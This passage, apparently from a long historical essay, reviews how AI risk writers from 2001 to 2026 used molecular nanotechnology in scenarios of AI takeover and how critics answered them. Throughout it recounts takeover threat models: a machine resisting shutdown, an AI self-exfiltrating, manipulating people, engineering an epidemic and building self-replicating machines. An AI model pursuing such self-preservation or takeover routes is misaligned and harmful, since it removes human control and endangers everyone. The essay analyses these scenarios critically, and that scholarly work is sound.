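His remedy was to build a benevolent AI before anyone built dangerous replicators. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, collects similar arguments from Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who proposed an "AGI Nanny" to protect humanity from hazards such as nanotechnology. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) lists sudden ways for humanity to end, roughly in order of likelihood, and puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom also thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could help against many other threats.

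In these arguments, nanotechnology was a reason to develop AI sooner. If assemblers are impossible, that reason disappears, but AI itself is no less dangerous.

By June 2001 Yudkowsky was worrying about AI itself. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to design a "Friendly AI", whose goals would stay benevolent while it rewrote its own program. This problem is much the same whatever tools the AI uses, so nanotechnology is only background to it. The front of the book carries praise from Drexler, who wrote that the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". The book came out three months before Smalley's article in *Scientific American*, so it could not respond to that article.

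### Omohundro's two technologies

On 4 November 2007, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked the audience at a meeting of Drexler's Foresight Institute to design the year 2030, assuming that both self-improving AI and "productive nanotechnology" existed. His website has the transcript alongside the abstract of his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He expected either technology to produce the other within a few years, because molecular factories would make computers powerful enough to simulate a human brain by brute force, and an AI could "solve the last remaining hurdles" to building molecular factories.

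Omohundro took his figures from *Nanosystems*. Drexler's tabletop factory would weigh about a kilogram, run on acetone and air, draw 1.3 kilowatts and make a kilogram of product an hour, including another factory. Its products would cost about a dollar a kilogram. Drexler's mechanical computer would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, perform a billion operations a second and use 60 billionths of a watt. A kilowatt would run more than 10^10 of these computers, which would fit in about a cubic millimetre. Omohundro called these designs very conservative and treated them as a lower bound on what the technology could do.

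A design can set a lower bound only if it would work, and a year earlier the National Research Council had declined to endorse Drexler's performance figures. Omohundro presented those figures without mentioning the review or any critic.

Omohundro's argument about AI motives does not depend on nanotechnology and applies even to an AI with ordinary robots or none. He reasoned that a system with almost any goal will try to use its resources efficiently, protect itself and acquire more resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to win chess games will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

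### From protein design to molecular nanotechnology in a week

The most influential text of the period is Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In a draft dated 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that he could find no existing major works on the subject to cite. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which also includes "Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk" by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder. They thought most nanoscale technologies posed no global danger, but that molecular manufacturing might pose several risks "of global scope and high probability".

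Yudkowsky argued that an AI thinking a million times faster than a person would experience a week as about 19,000 years. If it had to work through human hands and ordinary factories, it would spend nearly all of that time waiting. It would therefore want what he called rapid infrastructure, a way to act on the physical world at large scale and high speed. He chose molecular nanotechnology because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of identical, precise parts from which machines could copy themselves.

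In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI starts with proteins. It learns how they fold well enough to design working parts, then orders the molecules from commercial laboratories. Someone mixes them, and they form a crude machine in water that can take instructions. That machine builds better ones, which build better ones still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined the whole sequence taking about a week. Smalley's objections apply much more to some of these steps than to others.

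| Step | Where Smalley's objections apply |
|---|---|
| Predict protein structure and design parts | They don't. This is a problem of calculation. |
| Have the molecules made to order | They don't. Laboratories already sold this service. |
| Form a crude machine in water | The finger objections fail here, because the ribosome is such a machine. His question about detecting and correcting errors does apply. |
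| Build better machines, up to molecular nanotechnology | His doubts about leaving water, and about how few reactions would work reliably, apply in full. |
| Finish in about a week | They don't. He said the machines were impossible, and gave no estimate of how long a possible one would take. |

The step from soft machines to stiff ones, which Richard Jones also doubted, takes up a single sentence in Yudkowsky's chapter.

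The deadline is at least as doubtful as the chemistry. If a laboratory needs three days to fill an order and delivery takes another, a week allows one order and most of a second, so the crude machine would have to work almost at once. If it has ten kinds of protein part and fails when any one of them is wrong, each design would have to work 93 per cent of the time for the machine to have an even chance of success. With fifty kinds of part, the figure is nearly 99 per cent. Fifteen years later, a leading design program succeeded about one time in five at the simpler job of making a protein stick to a target. An AI could order many versions of each part, but someone would then have to test which ones worked.

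Yudkowsky presented the plan as something he had imagined, not as a forecast. He admitted that he was "not that smart" and said that an AI would try another route if one was blocked. He also wrote of "molecular nanotechnology, or some other form of rapid infrastructure". His argument needs an AI to gain fast, independent control of matter, and nanotechnology is his example of how it could do so.

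The chapter's passage on first movers supports this reading. Yudkowsky gave three illustrations of how the first AI past some threshold might shut out all the others. In one, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, before any other project does. In another, an AI absorbs the internet's computers and holds its rivals back through economic power, covert action or persuasion. Only the remaining one depends on nanotechnology. In it, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses that lead to disable the rival's research.

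Yudkowsky did not work out any other form of rapid infrastructure in as much detail. An imagined route can show that a superintelligence could do at least this well only if the route would work. If the step from soft machines to stiff ones takes years of experiments, the example no longer supports the one-week timeline, leaving only the general expectation that a superintelligence would find some other fast route.

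Yudkowsky still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, as he had in 1999. He argued that a Friendly AI could help people cope with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would supply huge computers that made AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. People who survived nanotechnology would still have to face AI.

### Hanson's doubts about self-sufficiency

Hanson, of George Mason University, objected on different grounds from Smalley. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued on a blog over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute was later called, published the exchange as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky used molecular nanotechnology as a test case, asking whether the first group to have it could get far ahead of everyone else.

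Hanson answered with parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists often imagined small units that could supply all their own needs, although modern economies had become rich through firms buying nearly everything they use from other firms. Drexler's factory was one of his examples. Control over atoms would not be enough to make it independent, he argued, because one device would also have to hold the whole manufacturing process, fully automated, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors. That would take artificial intelligence far beyond anything that existed.

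This last point is a strong objection to the idea that human engineers could build Drexler's factory, but a much weaker one to Yudkowsky's scenario, which begins with the AI already built. The rest of Hanson's case is harder to dismiss. Even a brilliant AI would have to discover and test all the small processes that suppliers around the world now handle, and it would have to do this alone or trade with people and remain dependent on them. His objection also applies to every other route to independent infrastructure, including conventional robots, and would hold even if mechanosynthesis were fully demonstrated.

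### The argument without nanotechnology

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's views, states the risk without mentioning nanotechnology. It describes a superintelligence that gets its physical power from "pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics" and could use them to take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, leaving people without enough to live on. The paper promises "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling" and recommends the 2008 chapter for a general overview. It gives no reason for leaving out nanotechnology, which may have been omitted to avoid putting newcomers off or simply for lack of space.

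Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the institute, made a similar argument in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). They compared people facing superintelligent machines to apes who watched humans invent fire, farming and guns. The machines would be better than people at manufacturing, gathering resources, science, social skills and strategy, and the comparison does not depend on which technology the machines use. This general claim is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's one-week scenario, but it gives less detail about how an AI would get from a computer to a factory.

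For years, Bostrom treated nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as separate dangers. Bostrom (2009) cited Drexler for the claim that nanotechnology might produce weapons more destructive than thermonuclear bombs, and in the next sentence cited Yudkowsky for the danger from superintelligent machines. He brought the two together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced the subject to a wide readership. The book describes a takeover in which an AI prepares in secret before acting openly, and retells Yudkowsky's protein scenario in a separate box.

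In the same chapter, Bostrom wrote that an AI might instead gain power by capturing political processes, manipulating financial markets or breaking into existing weapons systems. It would then not need to invent new weapons, though he thought these routes might be slower than building machinery that works at molecular speed. Nanotechnology is thus an example for Bostrom too, and it affects how fast and complete a takeover would be much more than whether an AI could attempt one.

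| Text | Example or premise? | Source for feasibility | Critic answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Premise of the case for hurrying AI | Drexler's estimate and recent laboratory work | Not where he gives the date |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Background | Carries Drexler's endorsement | Predates Smalley's main article |
| Omohundro's talk, 2007 | Premise of the exercise, but not of the argument about AI motives | *Nanosystems* | No |
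| Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | Main example of rapid infrastructure | *Nanosystems* | No |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 debate | Test case | Drexler's work | Hanson is the critic, on self-sufficiency |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Absent | None needed | Does not arise |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Not needed | None needed | Does not arise |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Example, and the fastest of several routes | Yudkowsky's scenario, and so Drexler | Not in the scenario |

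When these writers cite a source for the feasibility of nanotechnology, it is Drexler or someone relying on him. Bostrom's retelling attaches a well-known name to the idea but adds no new evidence about the chemistry. None of the passages that rely on nanotechnology addresses Smalley's arguments, or Jones's better ones. The 2003 dispute seems to have had little effect on how these writers described the technology, even though they wrote when it was most out of favour.

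### The LessWrong argument of June 2013

Readers of AI risk writing raised the Smalley–Drexler dispute. In June 2013 a doctoral student in computational materials science, posting as leplen on the forum LessWrong, asked whether nanotechnology was a good way to introduce people to AI risk. The post was titled *For FAI* (leplen, 2013), where FAI stands for Friendly AI.

leplen expected human-level AI and took its dangers seriously. But phrases such as "cracks protein folding" set off "every crackpot alarm I have", because they seemed to skip all the physics. Moving single atoms means climbing steep energy barriers, and the equations that describe them become rapidly harder to solve as atoms are added. leplen compared building molecular nanotechnology to making any Lego model you like by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded, and could not believe that a lack of intelligence was all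 that stopped people from making an assembler out of a few bottles of ordinary chemicals.

The comparison describes ordinary chemistry well, and leplen meant it to cover the clumsy, indirect tools that chemists have to use. Several commenters replied that it leaves out Drexler's main proposal, which is to have a machine press the bricks together instead of shaking the bin. The difficulty then lies in making the first such machine, where leplen's doubts still largely apply.

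leplen's main point was about persuasion. An AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning human institutions, so nanotechnology was a "burdensome detail", an addition that makes a story more vivid and less probable. The probability that both AI and nanotechnology arrive can't be higher than the probability that AI does. The detail also cost the cause its credibility with physicists and chemists, whom it badly needed. leplen was nervous about showing the literature to colleagues.

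Yudkowsky answered, "Standard reference: Nanosystems," and added that there was "lots and lots of physics" and that people had already had this discussion. leplen replied that the matter might be settled in Yudkowsky's mind but was not settled for his audience. Other commenters sided with Yudkowsky and said that anyone who doubted the physics should find the errors in the book, one by one.

leplen had been trying for three days to get hold of it, and named Smalley as "the canonical white haired Nobel Laureate" on the other side. Nanotechnology did not come up in materials science seminars, leplen wrote, and "it doesn't win you any grants". This is a first-hand report from inside the field, ten years after the letters, of how little standing the idea had. It says nothing about whether Smalley was right, and leplen claimed no firm view on that.

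Commenters gave three replies to the appeal to Smalley. One pointed out that he had endorsed a book arguing against evolution, and suggested that a man who underestimated what evolution could build might underestimate engineers too. This is a reason to discount his authority, but it does not address his chemical arguments. The same commenter made the stronger point that the 2006 review had not treated Smalley's critique as decisive and had recommended experiments. Another commenter said that Smalley had attacked a proposal Drexler never made, and asked for a criticism of a specific design on a specific page of *Nanosystems*.

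Yudkowsky then objected that leplen had first called the idea unsupported and, when shown support, had switched to calling it bad publicity. He wanted an admission of error before he would be persuaded on the second point. leplen answered that publicity had been the subject from the start, as the post's title showed. Each was partly right, because the title does ask about publicity, but the post also said prominently that nanotechnology might be physically impossible.

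The most damaging criticism of Yudkowsky came from a commenter who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology between about 1997 and 2003. The commenter wrote that "Drexler gets the physics right", but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the technology "go well beyond what Drexler has claimed". The commenter quoted the 2008 scenario and asked whether Drexler had ever implied that the crude first machine would work without a lot of trial and error. Nobody produced such a statement, and the warnings in Drexler's 1981 paper suggest that trial and error would be needed.

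The same commenter thought that an AI would need very powerful quantum computers to go as fast as Yudkowsky expected. Someone asked how natural selection had managed without them. The commenter replied that it had used trial and error, which an AI would do faster and with fewer mistakes. Both sides therefore expected an AI to outperform human researchers, but they disagreed over how many experiments it would need to run, and neither had a way to estimate the number.

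Another commenter questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that sound might carry instructions to the first machine. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so even the highest pitch people can hear, 20,000 cycles a second, has a wavelength of 7.5 centimetres, which is too long to aim at one molecule. Others answered that a small detector can pick up a long wave, and that the machines could all receive the same signal. That would be enough for a batch of identical machines making identical parts, which is all the early stage requires.

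Much of the thread concerned living cells. Supporters of nanotechnology cited them as proof that molecular machines can copy themselves, since the bacterium *E. coli* does so in 20 minutes. A biologist replied that cells show what is realistic, and that they look nothing like the designs in *Nanosystems*. Cells work in water, build from a few dozen standard units, and make so many mistakes that perhaps a tenth of the large proteins in a human body have an amino acid out of place. A critic responded that jet aircraft do things no bird can. The biologist accepted the comparison but added that jets depend on concentrated fuel and a great deal of industry, and do not reproduce.

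One supporter tried to show that slow copying would be enough, using the example of a self-contained mining and manufacturing unit the size of a bus that takes a week to build another. Doubling every week, such units would cover the Earth's surface in 44 weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but the supporter suspected that waste heat would make everything too hot before then. The supporter also noted that 10^13 units would break down too often for human technicians to maintain, so an AI would have to run them. The example shows how much follows from self-sufficiency, but it assumes Hanson's self-sufficient factory from the outset and doesn't explain how to build one.

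One commenter gave a good answer to the charge of burdensome detail. They argued that saying an AI could "for example" use nanotechnology adds only the claim that nanotechnology *or something equally powerful* is possible. Every alternative makes that claim more likely. If there were three independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 49 per cent. But the routes may not be independent, because slow experiments that held up nanotechnology would probably hold up other new physical technologies too.

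leplen accepted that an AI might build ordinary robots or take over the internet, and asked only why the literature kept stressing one of the less likely paths. Participants gave different explanations. One said that Yudkowsky and others simply believed an AI would probably do it. Another said the community took nanotechnology for granted, along with cryonics and parallel quantum worlds. A third defended it as a teaching device, because people tend to assume that a computer will always need humans and so would never kill them all, and nanotechnology gives them an obvious way for that to be false. Someone objected that the devil would serve just as well, and that a bad argument costs its user all credibility once an opponent refutes it. These are the guesses of readers, apart from the last defence, which is a frank account of one person's own reasons for using the example.

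leplen agreed to examine the physics properly, and a second post, *How probable is Molecular Nanotech*, followed on 29 June. The discussion there soon reached simulation. One participant thought it safe to assume that future computers could model a whole assembler from first principles. The reply was that chemists constantly adjust their "first principles" methods to fit experiments, and that an AI without an exact method could not skip that trial and error.

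## Nanotechnology in AI risk writing from 2015 to 2026

In 2022, Yudkowsky was still using the protein scenario, which Bostrom had retold in *Superintelligence* (2014), as his main example of how an AI could defeat humanity. Most other writers who argued for AI risk after 2014 relied on human helpers, hacked computers, robots and engineered diseases. In 2025 Yudkowsky also published a takeover story in which nanotechnology appears only at the end. Like the earlier texts, these differ in whether they treat nanotechnology as an example or a premise, why the author thinks it is feasible, and whether the author answers any critics.

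### "Diamondoid bacteria"

titotal traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to something Yudkowsky posted on Twitter on 15 September 2021. It reached a wider audience through *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. Yudkowsky published the list in June 2022. In its second item he claims that a capable enough AI, with even a modest connection to the outside world, could soon do without human infrastructure.

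Yudkowsky's 2022 example is the mail-order protein plan from his 2008 chapter, but the first nanofactory's machines now build "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight, copy themselves from elements in the air, and spread until they can kill everyone at once. The 2022 version drops the one-week deadline, the scenario's weakest number, but gives just as little explanation of how soft machines in water would lead to stiff ones. Yudkowsky added that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that this objection had become less common since AlphaFold 2. He was right about that, though neither Smalley nor Jones had based his argument on folding.

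Yudkowsky called the plan his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence would do at least this well and probably better. Nanotechnology is therefore an example in that item, but other items depend on it more. Yudkowsky treats an AI able to build a "nanosystem" as intelligent enough that a single mistake would be fatal. He also argues that whoever first builds a safe AI must use it for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His stand-in for such an act is using nanomachines to find and burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models.

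Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. But the choice of example affects the conclusion. He says that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act, and this seems most obvious when the act requires nanomachines. If a pivotal act were possible with less exotic technology, the builders might not need such a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky's list cites "pretty detailed analysis" as evidence that nanotechnology is feasible, but doesn't name the analysis. He meant *Nanosystems*, or at least regarded it as the main reference. *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online*, a forum announcement, quotes Yudkowsky telling anyone who discusses AGI strategy to learn one table of Drexler's calculated results. The National Research Council had declined to endorse performance figures of this kind in 2006.

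Drexler took part in some of these discussions. Under one of his own posts on LessWrong, a reader asked Yudkowsky how confident he was that such nanotechnology was physically possible. Yudkowsky answered, "We basically know it's possible," and pointed to living cells, physics and existing design work. Another reader remarked that Drexler, who wrote *Nanosystems*, was right there to ask about a roadmap, and argued that Yudkowsky kept missing the intermediate steps and the large amount of labour, probably robotic, that they would take. This reader thought that even a superintelligence could not skip that research by reading scattered papers from laboratories with different equipment and technicians. A commenter in the 2013 argument had made nearly the same complaint.

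### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

titotal's review of the failed diamond experiments, in September 2023, started from the phrase. titotal searched Google Scholar for "diamondoid bacteria" and found no matches. The term sounded like an expert's, so readers who looked it up and found nothing would conclude that Yudkowsky was making things up.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on 8 November 2023 that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria because the old word "causes people to panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways" for diamond. A covalent bond is a strong bond in which two atoms share electrons. The links along a protein's chain are covalent, but the folded chain is held in shape mostly by much weaker attractions. Yudkowsky meant machines that are also held in shape by covalent bonds.

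titotal thought the new term was worse. Every bacterium is already full of covalent bonds, so the words do not distinguish the proposed machines from ordinary life, and a reader who wants to check the claim has nothing to search for. The commenter who had debated feasibility with titotal was Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. He suggested "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", and titotal said that this would be far better because it would describe what Yudkowsky believed without borrowing a scientific term.

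Yudkowsky changed the label because of how people reacted to it, and he gave no sign of having lowered his estimate of the technology. The new label is still easier to defend, since the problems with diamond surfaces no longer apply to it directly. But it is also less closely connected to *Nanosystems*, because Drexler calculated his speeds and error rates for stiff, diamond-like materials. Those figures don't apply to a machine made of some unspecified, strongly bonded material.

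### Keeping the computers running

In late 2023 a reader suggested that Yudkowsky stop talking about the strength of materials and use engineered pandemics as his example. The reader's reasons were that pandemics need little beyond existing biology and that people took them seriously. Yudkowsky answered that pandemics were not a valid substitute in his argument, because "an ASI [artificial superintelligence] needs its own manufacturing infrastructure" before it can survive killing the people who keep its computers on, and a disease does not make chips or electricity. He preferred the example of algae, single cells about a thousandth of a millimetre across that copy themselves using sunlight. An AI that could redesign such cells to build computing hardware would no longer need people.

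He also worried that a story about a pandemic might make readers think of films in which the heroes beat the disease and track the AI to its hidden cave. He wanted them to understand that in real life they would simply fall over dead.

The point about manufacturing is the best reason given for keeping nanotechnology in the argument, because it ties the example to the AI's need for independent infrastructure. But nanotechnology is only one way to meet that need. Another reader proposed that an AI could sustain itself with existing robots. Yudkowsky first denied that a moderately smart AI could rebuild a collapsed economy that way, though he said "one well-directed algae cell could". When the reader pressed him, he said he rather expected that a full superintelligence could do it with existing robots, and so without molecular machines.

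A third reader had been telling people a different story, in which an epidemic leaves a small group of survivors who depend on the AI for treatment and have to maintain its hardware and build the beginnings of its own industry. The reader thought people responded better to this story than to nanotechnology, but said they had tried it on fewer than ten people.

### The takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

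Yudkowsky solved the infrastructure problem in a similar way in his next major statement of the case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The middle part of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes the plot chapter by chapter.

Nobody builds a molecular assembler in this part of the story. Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that made it and rents or steals computing power. It earns money through fraud and ordinary remote work, manipulates people, and promotes robotics and automated laboratories. It still depends on human industry, so it engineers an epidemic that lets it choose whom to save. Everyone relies on Sable's smaller sibling model for treatment, and robots take over the jobs of people who died.

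Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to understand its own workings and makes itself far more intelligent. It then turns to molecular engineering. In about a week of fast, parallel experiments, it develops "neo-ribosomes", factories a few nanometres across that assemble molecules with stronger bonds than natural ribosomes can. These lead to self-replicating machines as strong as diamond, which might double in number as often as once an hour.

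The book repeats the 2008 chapter's scenario of an AI developing molecular machines in a week, but places it after the AI has taken over. In the 2008 chapter, the AI needs the machines to win, and has to get them using mail-order proteins and one unwitting helper. In the book, it already has its own laboratories and robots. If Jones is right that nobody can get from soft machines to stiff ones, the end of the book's story changes, but humanity still loses.

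Kokotajlo and titotal had argued over this order of events in 2023. Kokotajlo did not think an AI had to invent nanotechnology before taking over the world. titotal replied that an invention made after humanity's defeat would be interesting but irrelevant to whether nanotechnology could cause the defeat.

In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their best guess at what physics allows. They confirm that the neo-ribosomes and "tiny molecular machines" are molecular nanotechnology. They say it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence could come to the physical limits. According to SuperSummary, they describe the details of Sable's plan as speculation and only humanity's defeat as a real prediction.

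### The online defence of nanotechnology

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contains their full argument for nanotechnology. They note that living cells already contain motors, pumps and a protein called kinesin that hauls cargo along fibres at up to 200 steps a second. Evolution had to build these by modifying what already existed, and each change had to be useful on its own. Even a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 100,000 that would take 768 generations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers should be able to do better because they can make several changes at once and choose stronger materials.

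This part of the case is sound, and it doesn't depend on Drexler. The supplement gives a doubling time of ten to twenty hours for many algae, and one hour for Drexler's machines. Starting from a trillionth of a gram, it takes about 90 doublings to reach a billion tonnes. That would take just under four days at one hour per doubling, or eight weeks at 15 hours. No real population could grow like this for long, because light and raw materials would run out. But the comparison suggests that Drexler's machines would matter less for copying themselves faster than for being tougher than living cells and making things that cells can't, such as computers.

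Yudkowsky and Soares also say in the supplement that Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* were deliberately conservative, and that they show mechanosynthesis would allow technology beyond anything in biology. As an example of this style of reasoning, they describe Robert Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny diamond or sapphire pressure vessel that he calculated could deliver 236 times as much oxygen to tissue as the same volume of red blood cells. They grant that building it "is another matter entirely". They also report that a later, atom-by-atom design for an arm like Drexler's needed only 2,596 atoms instead of millions. If a machine took one step per atom, half of these arms would be perfect at an error rate of about one in 3,700 steps, while Drexler's larger arm would require one in six million. The smaller arm is a far easier target, but the 2026 experiments,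 which failed between 3 and 16 per cent of the time, are still a long way from it.

The supplement proposes building such machines by starting with proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can make other things, such as bone and wood. They conclude that genomes could almost certainly produce tiny actuators that move individual atoms, and that these actuators could then build smaller and stronger tools.

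A chemistry writer who posts as bhauth had already disputed this kind of example in late 2023, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Yudkowsky had suggested that animals lack diamond bones because evolution never produced the right enzymes. bhauth answered that the obstacle is chemical. Bone is made of calcium phosphate, whose ingredients dissolve in water, where proteins can carry them. Diamond grows only through highly reactive intermediates that enzymes cannot stabilise.

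The difficulty comes from the structure of diamond, in which each carbon atom inside the crystal bonds to four others. Many of the reactions chemists use to join carbon atoms form a temporary double bond. A carbon atom that already has three fixed bonds can't form one, so adding the fourth neighbour takes something much more energetic. One reader had imagined an enzyme that added carbon atoms one after another, but agreed after considering this point that it would be very hard.

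bhauth's argument applies to proteins working in water. It doesn't rule out a tool in a vacuum that carries a reactive carbon atom, like the tools used on silicon in 2026. But the protein route starts in water, and the bone example doesn't show how proteins there could make parts for machines that work in a vacuum.

Yudkowsky and Soares never name Smalley in the supplement. They say only that *Nanosystems* "sparked a fair amount of controversy as scientists debated Drexler's arguments". They also quote Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Drexler had used Smalley's own version of that remark against him in 2003.

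The supplement also defines mechanosynthesis as building things "by directly moving atoms to the correct location", and compares it to placing single Lego bricks by hand. Drexler had rejected that description in 2003. The simplification probably helps a general reader, but it brings back the version of the idea that Smalley attacked, so anyone who went on to read Smalley's article would think that his objections applied to what Drexler proposed.

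Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could build such machines because the problem "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing to take long. Drexler and Jones had the same disagreement about experiments, as did Kokotajlo and titotal. The supplement does not estimate how many experiments the work would need.

Still, they say the guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", since a superintelligence would win even in a world without such a decisive technology. They also say the most likely outcome is that it would invent something at least as powerful as nanotechnology.

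### Other ways to take power

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways people could lose control. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and society gradually loses its ability to steer towards anything else. In the other, systems that seek influence behave well until some crisis, when many of them fail or turn against people at the same time. In both, the AI systems act through the companies, machines and institutions that people have already handed over to them. A LessWrong reader commenting on bhauth's post noted that Christiano describes the loss of control without mentioning biology or nanotechnology.

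The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the argument its most explicit form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which sets out a series of premises and assigns a probability to each. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his first premise as requiring AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. Because these skills already give people power, the premise can be true even if nobody invents any technology beyond the AI itself.

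Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a similar case in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He summarised Bostrom's argument, which he called "standard", in which a superintelligence invents cheap and overwhelming weapons. He then set it aside and assumed that each AI was only about as capable as a person. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that the computers that trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

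Karnofsky thought many AIs working together could recruit or threaten people, make money, and find a secure headquarters that would be hard to shut down. From there they could build robots and military equipment, develop weapons, or take over people's existing equipment. His argument relies on the AIs' numbers and coordination, and it is weakest for the period before they control their own servers and electricity.

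Robots are central to *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, governments allow AI systems to build a rapidly growing robot economy. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people and kill them with biological weapons. The robots come first because, as Yudkowsky had pointed out about pandemics, an AI that kills its workers needs replacements for them.

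*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, follows the same line as Karnofsky's account and compares advanced AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. One reader argued that this scenario should be the main concern, because anyone who could not handle it would have no hope against anything stronger. The reader allowed that a single self-improving AI might bypass this scenario by finding "some weird tricks". Nanotechnology would be one such trick, and in this view it is the exception to keep in mind after dealing with the main danger.

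| Text | Example or premise? | Physical means | Source for feasibility | Critic answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | Absent | Automated systems that people already depend on | None needed | Does not arise |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Not a premise | Whatever research, strategy, engineering and persuasion can win | None needed | Does not arise |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Not needed | Human allies, robots, military equipment, new weapons | None needed | Does not arise |
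| *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | Main example, and a measure of how capable a dangerous AI is | Protein-built nanofactory | Detailed analysis, not named | Only doubts about protein folding |
| Yudkowsky's comments, 2023 | Example of independent infrastructure | Redesigned algae; robots would also do | Living cells | titotal, on the wording |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Absent from the takeover, present in the ending | People, an epidemic and robots | Best guess at physical limits | Smalley not named |
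| The online supplement, 2025 | Likely outcome, but not a premise | Self-replicating molecular machines | Living cells, *Nanosystems*, Freitas | Mentions a controversy, names no critic |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Not needed | Robot economy and biological weapons | None needed | Does not arise |

Drexler disputed the other half of Yudkowsky's scenario. In 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute published his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which developed the ideas from his London talk. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had pictured a single, very intelligent agent with goals of its own. Drexler expected high intelligence to arrive as a large collection of specialised services, each doing a limited task, and AI development would be one of those tasks. People could have some systems propose plans and others criticise them, and none would need long-term goals. He didn't claim that the risks were zero, but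 in much of the report he argues against claims that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made about takeover.

Yudkowsky therefore relied on Drexler's account of molecular machines while disagreeing with him about the AI that would use them. These positions are consistent, because Drexler is an authority on molecular machines in a way that he isn't on AI. But Drexler's report shows that a person can believe in molecular manufacturing, expect very capable AI, and still think the danger of AI takeover is overrated.

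### What the example cost

According to titotal, the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called the idea "patently ridiculous". Another reader told Yudkowsky about several sceptical social media posts that cited his "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" as a key reason for rejecting the whole argument. Even some people who accepted the argument found the example unhelpful. Carlsmith listed diamondoid bacteria among the images that made AI risk feel unreal to him, though he still wrote a long report on the subject.

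titotal feared that scientific mistakes of this kind act as a filter. People who know chemistry, or who check what they read, notice the odd terms and leave, while people who accept any technical-sounding phrase stay. A movement that filters its members this way would become worse at noticing its own errors. leplen had raised a similar worry in 2013.

Some commenters defended the phrase. One pointed out that "-oid" means "resembling" in everyday English, so "diamondoid" is a natural word for something like diamond, however chemists use it. titotal replied that chemists had used the term for a particular family of molecules since the 1960s, and that a second meaning in the same field was bound to confuse people. Kokotajlo defended the substance, writing that Yudkowsky was an amateur guessing how to build something, so the failure of his first guess is very little evidence about what a million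 superintelligences could do in a year. That is true, but outside readers often judge an author's other claims by the one claim they can check.

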